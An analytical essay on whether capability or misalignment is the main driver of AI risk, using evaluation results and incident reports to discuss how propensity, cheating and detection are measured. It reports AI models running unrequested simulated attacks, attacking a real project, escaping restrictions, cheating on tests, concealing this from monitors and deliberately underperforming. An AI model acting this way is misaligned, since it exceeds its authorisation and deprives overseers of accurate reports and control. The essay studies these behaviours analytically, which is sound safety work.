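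Propensity is how often a system attempts a kind of behaviour when it is able to. To measure it, evaluators set a task that doesn't call for the behaviour but leaves an opportunity for it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes tests of this kind for whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The scenarios varied in the motivation for the research, the type of work, the model's autonomy and whether it faced replacement. A model may behave well in one situation and badly in another, so the results form a small norm of reaction, the table of outcomes that Lewontin wanted biologists to study.

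### Attempts and successes

A system completes a harmful act only if it attempts the act and the attempt succeeds. Over many runs, therefore:

rate of harmful acts = rate of attempts × rate of success among attempts

If a system attempts an attack in 20 percent of runs and half of its attempts succeed, it completes an attack in 10 percent of runs. Multiplying the two rates gives the right answer by definition, which is what Lewontin complained about in the equation behind the analysis of variance, but here testers can count both factors by reading the record of each run. The factors interact because they multiply, so a system does no damage if either its attempt rate or its skill is zero, however high the other is.

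In September 2026 AISI published the results of a test in which Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks that nobody had requested. Such attacks reach their targets through software the targets rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent, while the older GPT-5.5 never did. The tests touched no live systems, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

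Those are rates of completed attacks. Since a model can't succeed more often than it tries, Astra must have attempted an attack in at least 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in at least 6.3 percent. We can't infer anything more about attempts from the completion rates. The attempt and success rates in this table are invented, but every row is consistent with the completion rates that AISI found.

| Invented explanation of the rise | Sol: attempts × success | Astra: attempts × success |
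|---|---|---|
| Only willingness rose | 7.9% × 80% | 36.5% × 80% |
| Only skill rose | 40% × 15.8% | 40% × 73% |
| Skill rose and willingness fell | 63% × 10% | 36.5% × 80% |

The last row is probably wrong. AISI reports that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than OpenAI's earlier models, which suggests that attempts rose as well as completions. Results on the hardened range suggest that skill rose too. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also reports large gains when comparing the two models on hacking tasks, although neither model solved any of the hardest ones. So both factors probably increased, but we can't tell from this how much each contributed to the rise from 6.3 to 29.2 percent.

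Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 percent of AISI's cybersecurity tests. That is exactly twice 6.3 percent, but it does not show that half of Sol's attacks succeeded, because the tests were different and AISI counted any prohibited or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating.

We could do much better with attempt rates from the same test. Suppose Sol attempted an attack in 10 percent of runs and succeeded in 63 percent of its attempts, while Astra attempted one in 40 percent and succeeded in 73 percent. Raising only Sol's attempt rate to Astra's level would add 18.9 percentage points to Sol's completion rate, and raising only its success rate would add 1 point. The whole rise is 22.9 points, so the remaining 3 points require both changes. No fact about the models determines how to divide those 3 points between attempts and success, just as nothing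 determined how to divide the 20 joint units in the Scramble table. But the 3 points are a small part of the rise, so attempts would account for between 83 and 96 percent of it, whichever change we made first.

Even an attempt rate depends on the test setup as well as the model. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A flat refusal might have led Astra to attack less often, but it couldn't have affected Sol and GPT-5.5, which never asked. When AISI tried stricter instructions that limited the test to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

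The success rate is also misleading because it covers only the attempts that a model chose to make. AISI warns that sophisticated models might commit sabotage only when they are confident of success. Such a model would succeed in nearly all its attempts, even if it would fail most of the time when ordered to try. Its attempt rate would also rise as it became more skilled, even if its aims stayed the same. Evaluators can keep the model's choices from skewing the success rate by ordering it to attempt sabotage every time, as they do in capability tests, but it may succeed at a different rate when ordered than when it chooses to act.

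### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time. The length of a task is METR's estimate of how long it would take a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested Sol in June, it got three very different time horizons, depending on how it scored cheating.

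METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task disallows. Sol sometimes extracted hidden information about the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

| How cheating attempts count | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
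| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

A model's success rate can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if we drop those six tasks.

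The capability in question is what the model could do if it kept to the rules, and nobody observed that on the six tasks. Counting them as failures assumes the model would have solved none of them without breaking the rules, while counting them as successes assumes it would have solved all six, so its honest success rate must lie between 20 and 80 percent. Similarly, 11.3 hours and the figure above 270 hours are roughly the two ends of the range for Sol.

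The middle figure rests on the assumption that Sol would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others, which is doubtful if it tended to cheat on tasks it couldn't solve. Dropping the tasks where it cheated also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval runs to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

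Whether to count the cheating depends partly on what the number is for. A firm that wants to know whether Sol can write reliable software should ignore answers Sol got by breaking the test. Someone who wants to know how much damage Sol could do may reasonably count them, because finding a way around a test takes skill.

A model can also lower its capability score by deliberately underperforming on evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. Because Astra was acting under instruction, the result doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. But a tester who sees a low score from a model with this ability can't be certain that the model was unable to do better.

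### What a low rate of misconduct can hide

Counting misconduct requires detecting it. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI used a language model as a monitor to read the full record of each test and mark any attempt to cheat. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified, but it still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

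Other ways of detecting the cheating worked badly. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Models often didn't mention the cheating in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write while working. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

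The rate of misbehavior that testers observe is the true rate multiplied by the proportion of cases they detect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of runs and testers catch 90 percent of those cases, so they observe a rate of 18 percent. If the next model misbehaves just as often but is better at hiding it, so testers catch only 45 percent of cases, they observe 9 percent, and misbehavior appears to have halved.

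In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor, because it can better control its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Reduced detection could therefore explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because the evidence that Astra can evade OpenAI's monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so.

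METR found Sol's cheating and concealment fairly overt and was somewhat reassured, because a developer that catches such behavior would probably catch worse behavior too. If future models showed much less misconduct, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to evade detection. An observed misconduct rate of zero could then be evidence of either good conduct or skill at hiding misconduct.

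A model may also behave well because it notices that it is in a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding important information. After the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across 26 evaluations. But the models often showed in their reasoning that they knew they were being evaluated, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. They couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

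Conversely, a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack freely because it expects no real harm. AISI names this awareness as the main limitation of its results on Astra. Both possibilities make it hard to predict a model's behavior outside a test from its behavior inside one.

AISI examined this more directly after an incident in the summer of 2026. AISI says it was comparing two cyber ranges at the time, using seven models and 122 runs in total. During the testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the exercise. AISI later restarted the model from a summary of its actions and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person. The Indian Express reported in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that the rate of attacks did not fall. Mythos 5 often justified itself by wrongly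 concluding that its targets were simulated. It never made the opposite mistake, so its stated belief looks more like an excuse for the attack than its cause.

### Does misbehaviour rise with capability?

AISI's study of cheating is the broadest evidence that misalignment does not necessarily rise with capability. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, but across developers the more capable models did not try more often. AISI infers that training techniques, including those meant to align a model, substantially affect how often it cheats. It adds that the consequences could grow even if the rate stayed the same, because better models may cheat in more damaging and less detectable ways. In the terms of the Scramble table, capability can increase the harm while motive stays fixed.

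The Mythos 5 incident is evidence on the other side. Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record and counted how often each model began the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 did so in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models under similar conditions. AISI also found that Mythos 5 reasoned its way towards a convenient conclusion more often than less capable Anthropic models.

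The replays come closer to a pure measure of propensity than AISI's figures for Astra, because they count attempted attacks rather than completed ones. Anthropic said the original attempt did not succeed, so a count of completed attacks would have missed it. But the replays started from a situation that Mythos 5 had got itself into. The other models might rarely have reached that point, or they might have misbehaved differently at an earlier one. With only one model far above the rest, we can't tell whether its greater capability or something particular about its training was responsible.

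OpenAI's comparison of Sol and Astra seems to contradict AISI's. After its agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol did this 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and that Astra never did.

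| What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target, in OpenAI's evaluation | 48% | 0% |
| Serious misalignment flags in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | the basis for comparison | about half as many as Sol |
| Completing an unrequested simulated attack, in AISI's tests | 6.3% | 29.2% |

All three results can be true. AISI counted completed attacks, so greater skill could have raised its figure, while OpenAI's first figure concerns a choice that may need less skill. The situations also differed, and a model trained to respect its limits in one may not do so in another. A few days after the release, OpenAI revised its system card to clarify how its evaluations related to training, and added that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The fall from 48 percent to zero is much larger than the fall by half in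 the coding tasks. If Astra had simply become more obedient everywhere, we might expect the improvements to be more alike.

Comparing Astra with Sol is a poor way to find out how capability affects conduct, because OpenAI changed both capability and alignment training between the two models. OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment at stages ranging from the data used at the start of training to the grading of its behaviour at the end. If these changes hid a tendency for capability to make conduct worse, the two models would look much as they do in OpenAI's tests. Historians have the same trouble separating the effects of the new weapons from those of the new rivalry.

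AISI has found that the amount of computing a model may use on a task affects its measured capability. A tester could therefore give one model different amounts and count its attempts to misbehave at each level. The model's training would stay the same throughout, but the test would not separate the effect of greater skill from the effect of having more time to misbehave.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether models fail by systematically pursuing goals that nobody intended or by acting nonsensically. They split the errors into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes when the same model repeats the same task. If the right answer is 10, the error is all bias for a model that always answers 12, and all variance for a model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. The average squared error is 4 in both cases.

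Across all the tasks and leading models measured, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size differed between experiments. These results weaken the idea that more capable systems will fail mainly by consistently pursuing the wrong goal. But variance's share of the error can rise even when variance itself falls. If bias falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, variance rises from 40 to 75 percent of the error, although the model has become less erratic. Bias can also be harmful when it is a small share of the error, for example if it is a consistent tendency to attack other people's computers.

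### Do capable agents come to seek power?

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that capability would lead almost any sufficiently advanced agent to act dangerously, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). An agent is more likely to achieve nearly any goal if it has more resources and if nobody switches it off or changes the goal. A capable enough agent will realise this, so it will tend to acquire resources and resist interference, even if its goal has nothing to do with power.

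This would make capability a cause of motive, as Headrick thought a technological advantage was for the imperial powers. But in this argument the agent's final goal stays the same and the agent finds a new means to it, like the shopper who buys more bread when the price falls. So capability has created misalignment if the term includes conduct that nobody intended, but not if it means only wrong final goals. Tests of propensity would record the unintended conduct as a rise in attempts.

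Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They proved that in certain simplified environments, the optimal strategies for most possible goals tend to keep more options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Critics doubt that we can learn much from the result about systems that anyone will build, because developers don't pick goals at random and training doesn't produce optimal strategies.

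The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions the argument even when an agent's desires are random. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he finds that rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. He finds no leaning towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the results at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. Defenders of the prediction can reply that keeping one's options open already covers much of what people fear.

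The recent incidents fit the argument in one respect. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network, and it attacked the real software project only after its first attempts failed. The attack was a means to the task, and a much less capable model might not have thought of it. But Mythos 5 was looking for the answer to a single test, which is far from gathering power for general use. METR did not report systematic power-seeking by Sol either, and thought OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught it.

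If capability were enough to produce this kind of conduct, attempts to cheat should also have become more common as models improved, but AISI found no such trend. However, Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about far more capable agents, so its absence in today's models is only weak evidence against their argument.

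## Is it a well-posed question whether capability or misalignment is the main driver of AI risk?

Even perfect measurements of capability and propensity wouldn't show which is the main driver of AI risk, meaning the chance that AI systems cause catastrophic harm. A tester who knew exactly how often a model attempts an attack and how often its attempts succeed would still have to decide what "main" means. People who take sides in this dispute often use the word differently.

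### Who names which driver?

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of customers and described it in a document called a system card. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes two of the company's statements that look contradictory: Mythos Preview was its "best-aligned model" to date, and it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model the company had released.

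Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to a mountain guide. A skilled guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because clients hire skilled guides for harder climbs. Anthropic attributes the model's risk to its greater capabilities and the new uses they allow, "rather than to any regression in their alignment". A more capable model does more damage when it acts on a bad intention or misunderstands a request. It often uses methods that are harder for its users to follow. People also give it wider access and watch it less closely, because it needs less help.

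Incidents inside the company fit this account. Early versions of Mythos Preview were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6, the model before it, but their mistakes could be damaging. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it stopped all similar evaluations across the company, despite warnings to be careful. Another version, told to try to escape from a secured computer as a test, succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites.

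Part of the increase in risk came from people's decisions. If Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only the access and autonomy it gave Opus 4.6, the risk would probably have risen less. "Capability raised the risk" therefore describes a total effect that includes the effect of those decisions, just as the total effect of weapons that made governments more ambitious includes the effect of that ambition.

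Others emphasise capability because they want to stop its growth. *The Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops AI smarter than humans this decade, and recommends not building it at all. That recommendation is about which factor to change, so someone could agree with it and still think that misalignment is what would make such a system deadly.

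People who emphasise misalignment often take capability for granted. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, once framed the problem as the probability of an existential catastrophe from misalignment, given that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as people across the board. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Because the question takes AGI as given, its answer can't show how much capability matters.

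An essay addressed to the fund, *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, argues that this comparison leaves out the main danger, which is that people will deliberately use AI to do harm. It predicts that this will happen well before systems cause harm on their own. *Alignment is not all you need* adds causes that fit none of these categories. Competition may push even careful developers to release unsafe systems, the first to build advanced AI may gain permanent power over everyone else, and people whose labour nobody needs may lose any way to insist on fair treatment.

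The phrase "misalignment risk" adds to the confusion because it describes a way harm can happen rather than its cause. Harm of this kind requires both a tendency to do something nobody intended and enough capability to do damage. This is why Mythos Preview could be the least misaligned of Anthropic's models and still carry the most misalignment risk.

### How do risk assessments combine the two?

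The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, considers capabilities and propensities together when it assesses loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems. It doesn't name either factor as the main driver. In a passage quoted in ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, it says that loss of control "becomes more likely" if systems are misaligned. This compares the risk with and without misalignment, and it is compatible with capability mattering just as much.

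The review's experts can't yet determine how today's capabilities and propensities would scale into a loss of control. They also find it hard to set the level of danger at which a model would legally require safeguards, partly because capabilities may interact in poorly understood ways.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement on what researchers should study, calls this kind of assessment "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It repeats the international review's judgement that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control. If that is right, even a badly misaligned model couldn't yet cause one, because it lacks the capability. But the review appeared in February 2026, before the summer's incidents, and its judgement may not last.

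Developers also combine estimates of attempts and success. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview, estimates the two separately. The estimate of attempts draws on tests and records of the model's behaviour, while the estimate of success concerns whether monitoring and security would stop the model.

Anthropic then applies this to six pathways, such as undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company's control, and grades each reason to think major harm is unlikely. It gives the model's likely lack of propensity "moderate" weight on five pathways. It gives monitoring and related safeguards moderate weight on two and weak weight on the rest. So Anthropic relied at least as much on the model's good conduct as on its own safeguards. It judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

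Anthropic attributed the low level of the risk largely to alignment and its increase to capability. These two explanations are consistent, because the reason a quantity is low can differ from the reason it has risen. Someone who asks for the main driver has to specify whether they want to explain the level or the increase.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 has a more detailed risk model, which the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* tries to reconstruct. The risk model divides most of the risk into three kinds of misalignment: the kind Anthropic has already observed, unknown misalignment that pervades an AI's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The risk from each kind is the product of three factors, which are roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the company is to fail to prevent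 that harm.

Even within one company's risk analysis, different factors keep the risk low in different cases, so no single factor is the main reason. Anthropic rates the kind of misalignment it has already observed as highly likely, so its argument that the risk is low depends on the harm being limited and the safeguards working. For unknown misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, it is only somewhat confident in its safeguards, and its argument depends on this kind being very unlikely.

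Capability also affects the evidence about misalignment, which complicates any ranking of the two. Anthropic considers unknown misalignment unlikely partly because it hasn't seen any, but that reasoning works only if models are bad at hiding what they do. In April, the company said it was less confident about Mythos Preview than about earlier models, partly because Mythos Preview is more skilled.

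Outside reviewers have agreed with Anthropic's conclusions more than with its arguments. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on Opus 4.6, it accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible" but considered several supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

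### An example with three causes

Suppose that over the next ten years there is a probability of 0.5 that someone builds an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe. Such a system causes one if it is misaligned, which has a probability of 0.2, or if people misuse it, which has a probability of 0.1. The three are independent, and all the figures are invented. The risk is

0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1)] = 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14

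If we ask how much of this risk each cause supplied, the amounts should add up to 0.14. We can get such amounts if we ask only about the routes to catastrophe. In 100 worlds like this one, we would expect 14 catastrophes, with 9 involving misalignment without misuse, 4 involving misuse without misalignment, and 1 involving both. So we can say that misalignment is a more common route to catastrophe than misuse, much as a historian can say that malaria killed more soldiers than battle did.

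Capability is present in all 14 catastrophes, so it is not a third route alongside misalignment and misuse. No part of any one catastrophe can be marked off as due to capability. The skill to break into a computer and the tendency to do so without permission are as different as the bricks and the mortar in Lewontin's wall. A rule such as the Shapley value can still divide the 0.14, crediting capability with 51 percent, misalignment with 33 and misuse with 15, but the division comes from the rule and not from the catastrophes.

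If we ask about differences, we get answers as soon as we choose a baseline for each cause.

| Change (invented figures) | Risk that remains | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove capability | 0 | 0.14 |
| Remove misalignment | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Remove misuse | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Halve capability, to 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Halve misalignment, to 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| Cut misalignment to 0.02 | 0.059 | 0.081 |

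Capability ranks first if we compare the effects of removing each cause completely. But halving capability lowers the risk by only 0.07, while cutting misalignment to a tenth of its level lowers it by 0.081, so misalignment ranks first in that comparison. Both comparisons use the same probabilities and differ only in their baselines. Someone who imagines a modest slowdown in AI development and a breakthrough in alignment research will probably rank misalignment first, and someone who imagines a complete halt and a modest improvement in training will rank capability first.

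The ranking doesn't depend entirely on the baselines. Cutting capability always reduces the risk more than cutting misalignment by the same proportion. For example, a 10 percent cut in capability reduces the risk by 10 percent, while the same cut in misalignment reduces it by only 6.4 percent. Misalignment would have to fall by 78 percent, to about 0.044, to reduce the risk as much as halving capability does. If capability falls by more than about 64 percent, even eliminating misalignment would reduce the risk less, because misuse would remain.

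The reductions in the first three rows add up to 0.27, nearly twice the whole risk, because they overlap, just as removing either smoking or asbestos would prevent some of the same cancers. They also depend on what else has changed. If developers cut the probability of misalignment to 0.02, removing the rest of it would reduce the risk by only 0.009, while removing misuse would reduce it by 0.049. Misuse would then be the more important of the two, although its probability had not changed.

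The example assumes that misalignment and misuse are independent, which may be wrong. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that a method for stopping an AI from doing harm on command would almost certainly also stop it from doing harm that its user didn't intend. The tests of Mythos Preview give this some support. Anthropic's testers succeeded in misusing it less than half as often as they did with Opus 4.6, and it also showed less than half as much behaviour related to deception.

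If one kind of training halves both misalignment and misuse, the risk falls by 0.0675, almost as much as it would from halving capability. So capability has the largest effect in the table partly because misalignment and misuse are treated as separate problems. Capability may also increase misalignment. One reason given in Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* is that AIs with more powerful hidden reasoning are more likely to deceive their developers and work against them. In that case, halving capability would reduce the risk by more than 0.07.

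### Which factor explains the variation?

The essay on misuse calls it the "first principle component" of risk. In statistics, a first principal component is the combination of measurements along which a set of cases varies most. The phrase was probably meant loosely, but the statistical meaning gives another way to read the question. We can ask which factor accounts for more of the variation in risk among models, years and forecasts.

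Whether capability or misalignment is the main driver depends on which cases are considered, as Lewontin found for genes and environment. Leaving misuse aside, we can treat risk as capability multiplied by misalignment and consider two invented sets of cases. In each set, capability and misalignment each have two levels, and all four combinations are equally common.

| Cases compared (invented) | Capability | Misalignment | Variance due to capability | Variance due to misalignment | Interaction |
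|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from different years | 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.15 or 0.25 | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| Models from different developers in one year | 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.05 or 0.35 | 2% | 97% | 1% |

Capability accounts for most of the variation in risk across years, and misalignment accounts for nearly all of it across developers, although the same rule combines the two causes in both comparisons. Capability explains very little of the variation across developers because they all have about the same capability.

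Real models may resemble this to some extent. Capability has grown from one generation to the next, while AISI found no matching trend in attempts to cheat, and Mythos 5 stood out from the other models in Anthropic's replays. But nobody can calculate the real shares yet, because researchers have no agreed scale for measuring either factor across all models, and the figures for misconduct come from different tests.

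Forecasts also vary, with experts' opinions on loss of control ranging from implausible to fairly likely, according to ASIS International. We could ask each expert for the probability that AI becomes capable enough and the probability that such an AI would be misaligned, then see which answers differ more. If most experts gave similar answers about capability and very different ones about misalignment, misalignment would be the main source of their disagreement, but not necessarily of the risk, since they could all agree about the more dangerous factor.

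### What might "main" usefully mean?

There is a strong case that capability is the main driver, because several routes to harm depend on it. A misaligned AI needs to be capable to do serious harm, and so does an AI that a terrorist turns to for help. Anyone who is unsure whether misalignment or misuse is more dangerous therefore has a reason to limit capability, which reduces both risks. Limiting capability also protects against routes that nobody has thought of, as long as they depend on it too.

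The argument is limited because capability isn't the only cause common to every route. Inadequate safeguards are another, since a perfect safeguard would stop a harmful act regardless of who or what started it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were off for contractors for eleven months, a lapse unrelated to the models' capability or behavior. If we added safeguard failure to the example as another necessary factor, removing it would eliminate the whole risk, just as removing capability would.

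"Main" may also mean the factor behind a change in risk. To find it, we have to compare two points in time or two models. Suppose that in the invented example capability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, misalignment falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and misuse stays at 0.1. The risk rises from 0.14 to 0.152. Depending on which change we count first, capability raises the risk by between 0.057 and 0.084, and the improvement in alignment lowers it by between 0.045 and 0.072. We can't say exactly how much each contributed, but in either order the risk rose because capability did.

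Anthropic made the same kind of claim about Mythos Preview, with Opus 4.6 as the baseline. The claim was well-posed, and the company had some evidence for it. But a change in estimated risk may also reflect new information about an old model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), in August the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The models may have been just as misaligned in April, before anyone noticed.

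OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, seems to support the view that misalignment is the main driver of AI risk. OpenAI's tests found that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes did more than users had authorised without checking with them (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

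Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and worse at keeping to limits. Because its capability and its misalignment had both grown, comparing it with its predecessor doesn't by itself show which one made it riskier. We can still ask which one made the difference to OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had planned to release the model, and probably would have if it had been just as capable but had kept to its limits. By this test misalignment was decisive for the release, but that doesn't show it was decisive for the risk. None of the press accounts gives a rate of misconduct for either model, so outsiders can't judge how large the change was.

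Companies restricted other models for different reasons. Transformer reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills, not because of concerns about its alignment. The company feared that a public release could lead to widespread cyberattacks, which is a concern about capability and misuse. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for a similar reason, since it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

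Another unreleased model is less informative. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release "Model 2", which seemed more powerful than its best public models. It told Axios that it often trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so its decision needn't reflect a worry about capability or misalignment.

Both capability and misalignment played a part in a pause at OpenAI in September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further precautions. One agent's misconduct prompted the pause, but OpenAI chose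 which models to include based on capability.

Anthropic's commitments on misalignment similarly take effect when a model passes a capability threshold, as Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in the company's first report on misalignment risk from its deployed models. This makes sense if the factors multiply, but it doesn't mean that capability is more dangerous than misalignment, only that it is a convenient point to start worrying about both.

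### Which factor is cheaper to change?

Someone deciding what to do about AI risk mainly needs to know which factor is easier to change. In the simplest case, with only misalignment and capability, the risk is

risk = capability × misalignment

With the earlier figures, the risk is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. Halving either factor reduces it to 0.05, and removing either reduces it to zero. The same proportional cut to either factor always has the same effect, whatever their sizes, so the arithmetic gives no reason to work on one first. The better choice is whichever is easier to reduce by a given proportion.

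Including misuse somewhat strengthens the case for cutting capability. In the full example, cutting capability by 1 percent reduces the risk by 1 percent, compared with 0.64 percent for misalignment and 0.29 percent for misuse. Working on misalignment is still the better choice if cutting it by 1 percent costs less than 64 percent of what the same cut in capability costs. This comparison requires estimates of the costs, but not of each cause's share of the risk. People who disagree about the main driver may actually disagree about the costs.

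Limiting capability means giving up some of the benefits people want from capable systems. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's value, especially in defending computers against attack, justified risks it considered manageable. Improving alignment can also mean giving something up, and Rai quotes Jain as saying that there is "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness, which is giving up on a hard task before finishing it. According to Mint, OpenAI had to balance making the model persistent against keeping it from doing things nobody had authorised. If the same training makes a model both more persistent and less obedient, developers may be unable to reduce capability or misalignment without affecting the other, and what they give up by reducing either depends on how much of the other they are willing to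 accept.

The answer also depends on who is deciding. A company can retrain its own model to behave better, but if it stops making more capable models, its competitors may bring the same capability into the world a little later, just as Britain would have annexed the territory if France had not. Capability may therefore be a factor for governments to work on together rather than for a single company. Following the advice in *The Problem* would presumably require governments to act together.

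The time period matters too. The example covered ten years, and a pause that halved the chance of a dangerous system being built in that time would halve the risk. Over fifty years, the same pause might only postpone the danger. It would then reduce the risk only to the extent that people used the extra time to improve alignment, safeguards or the institutions that control AI.
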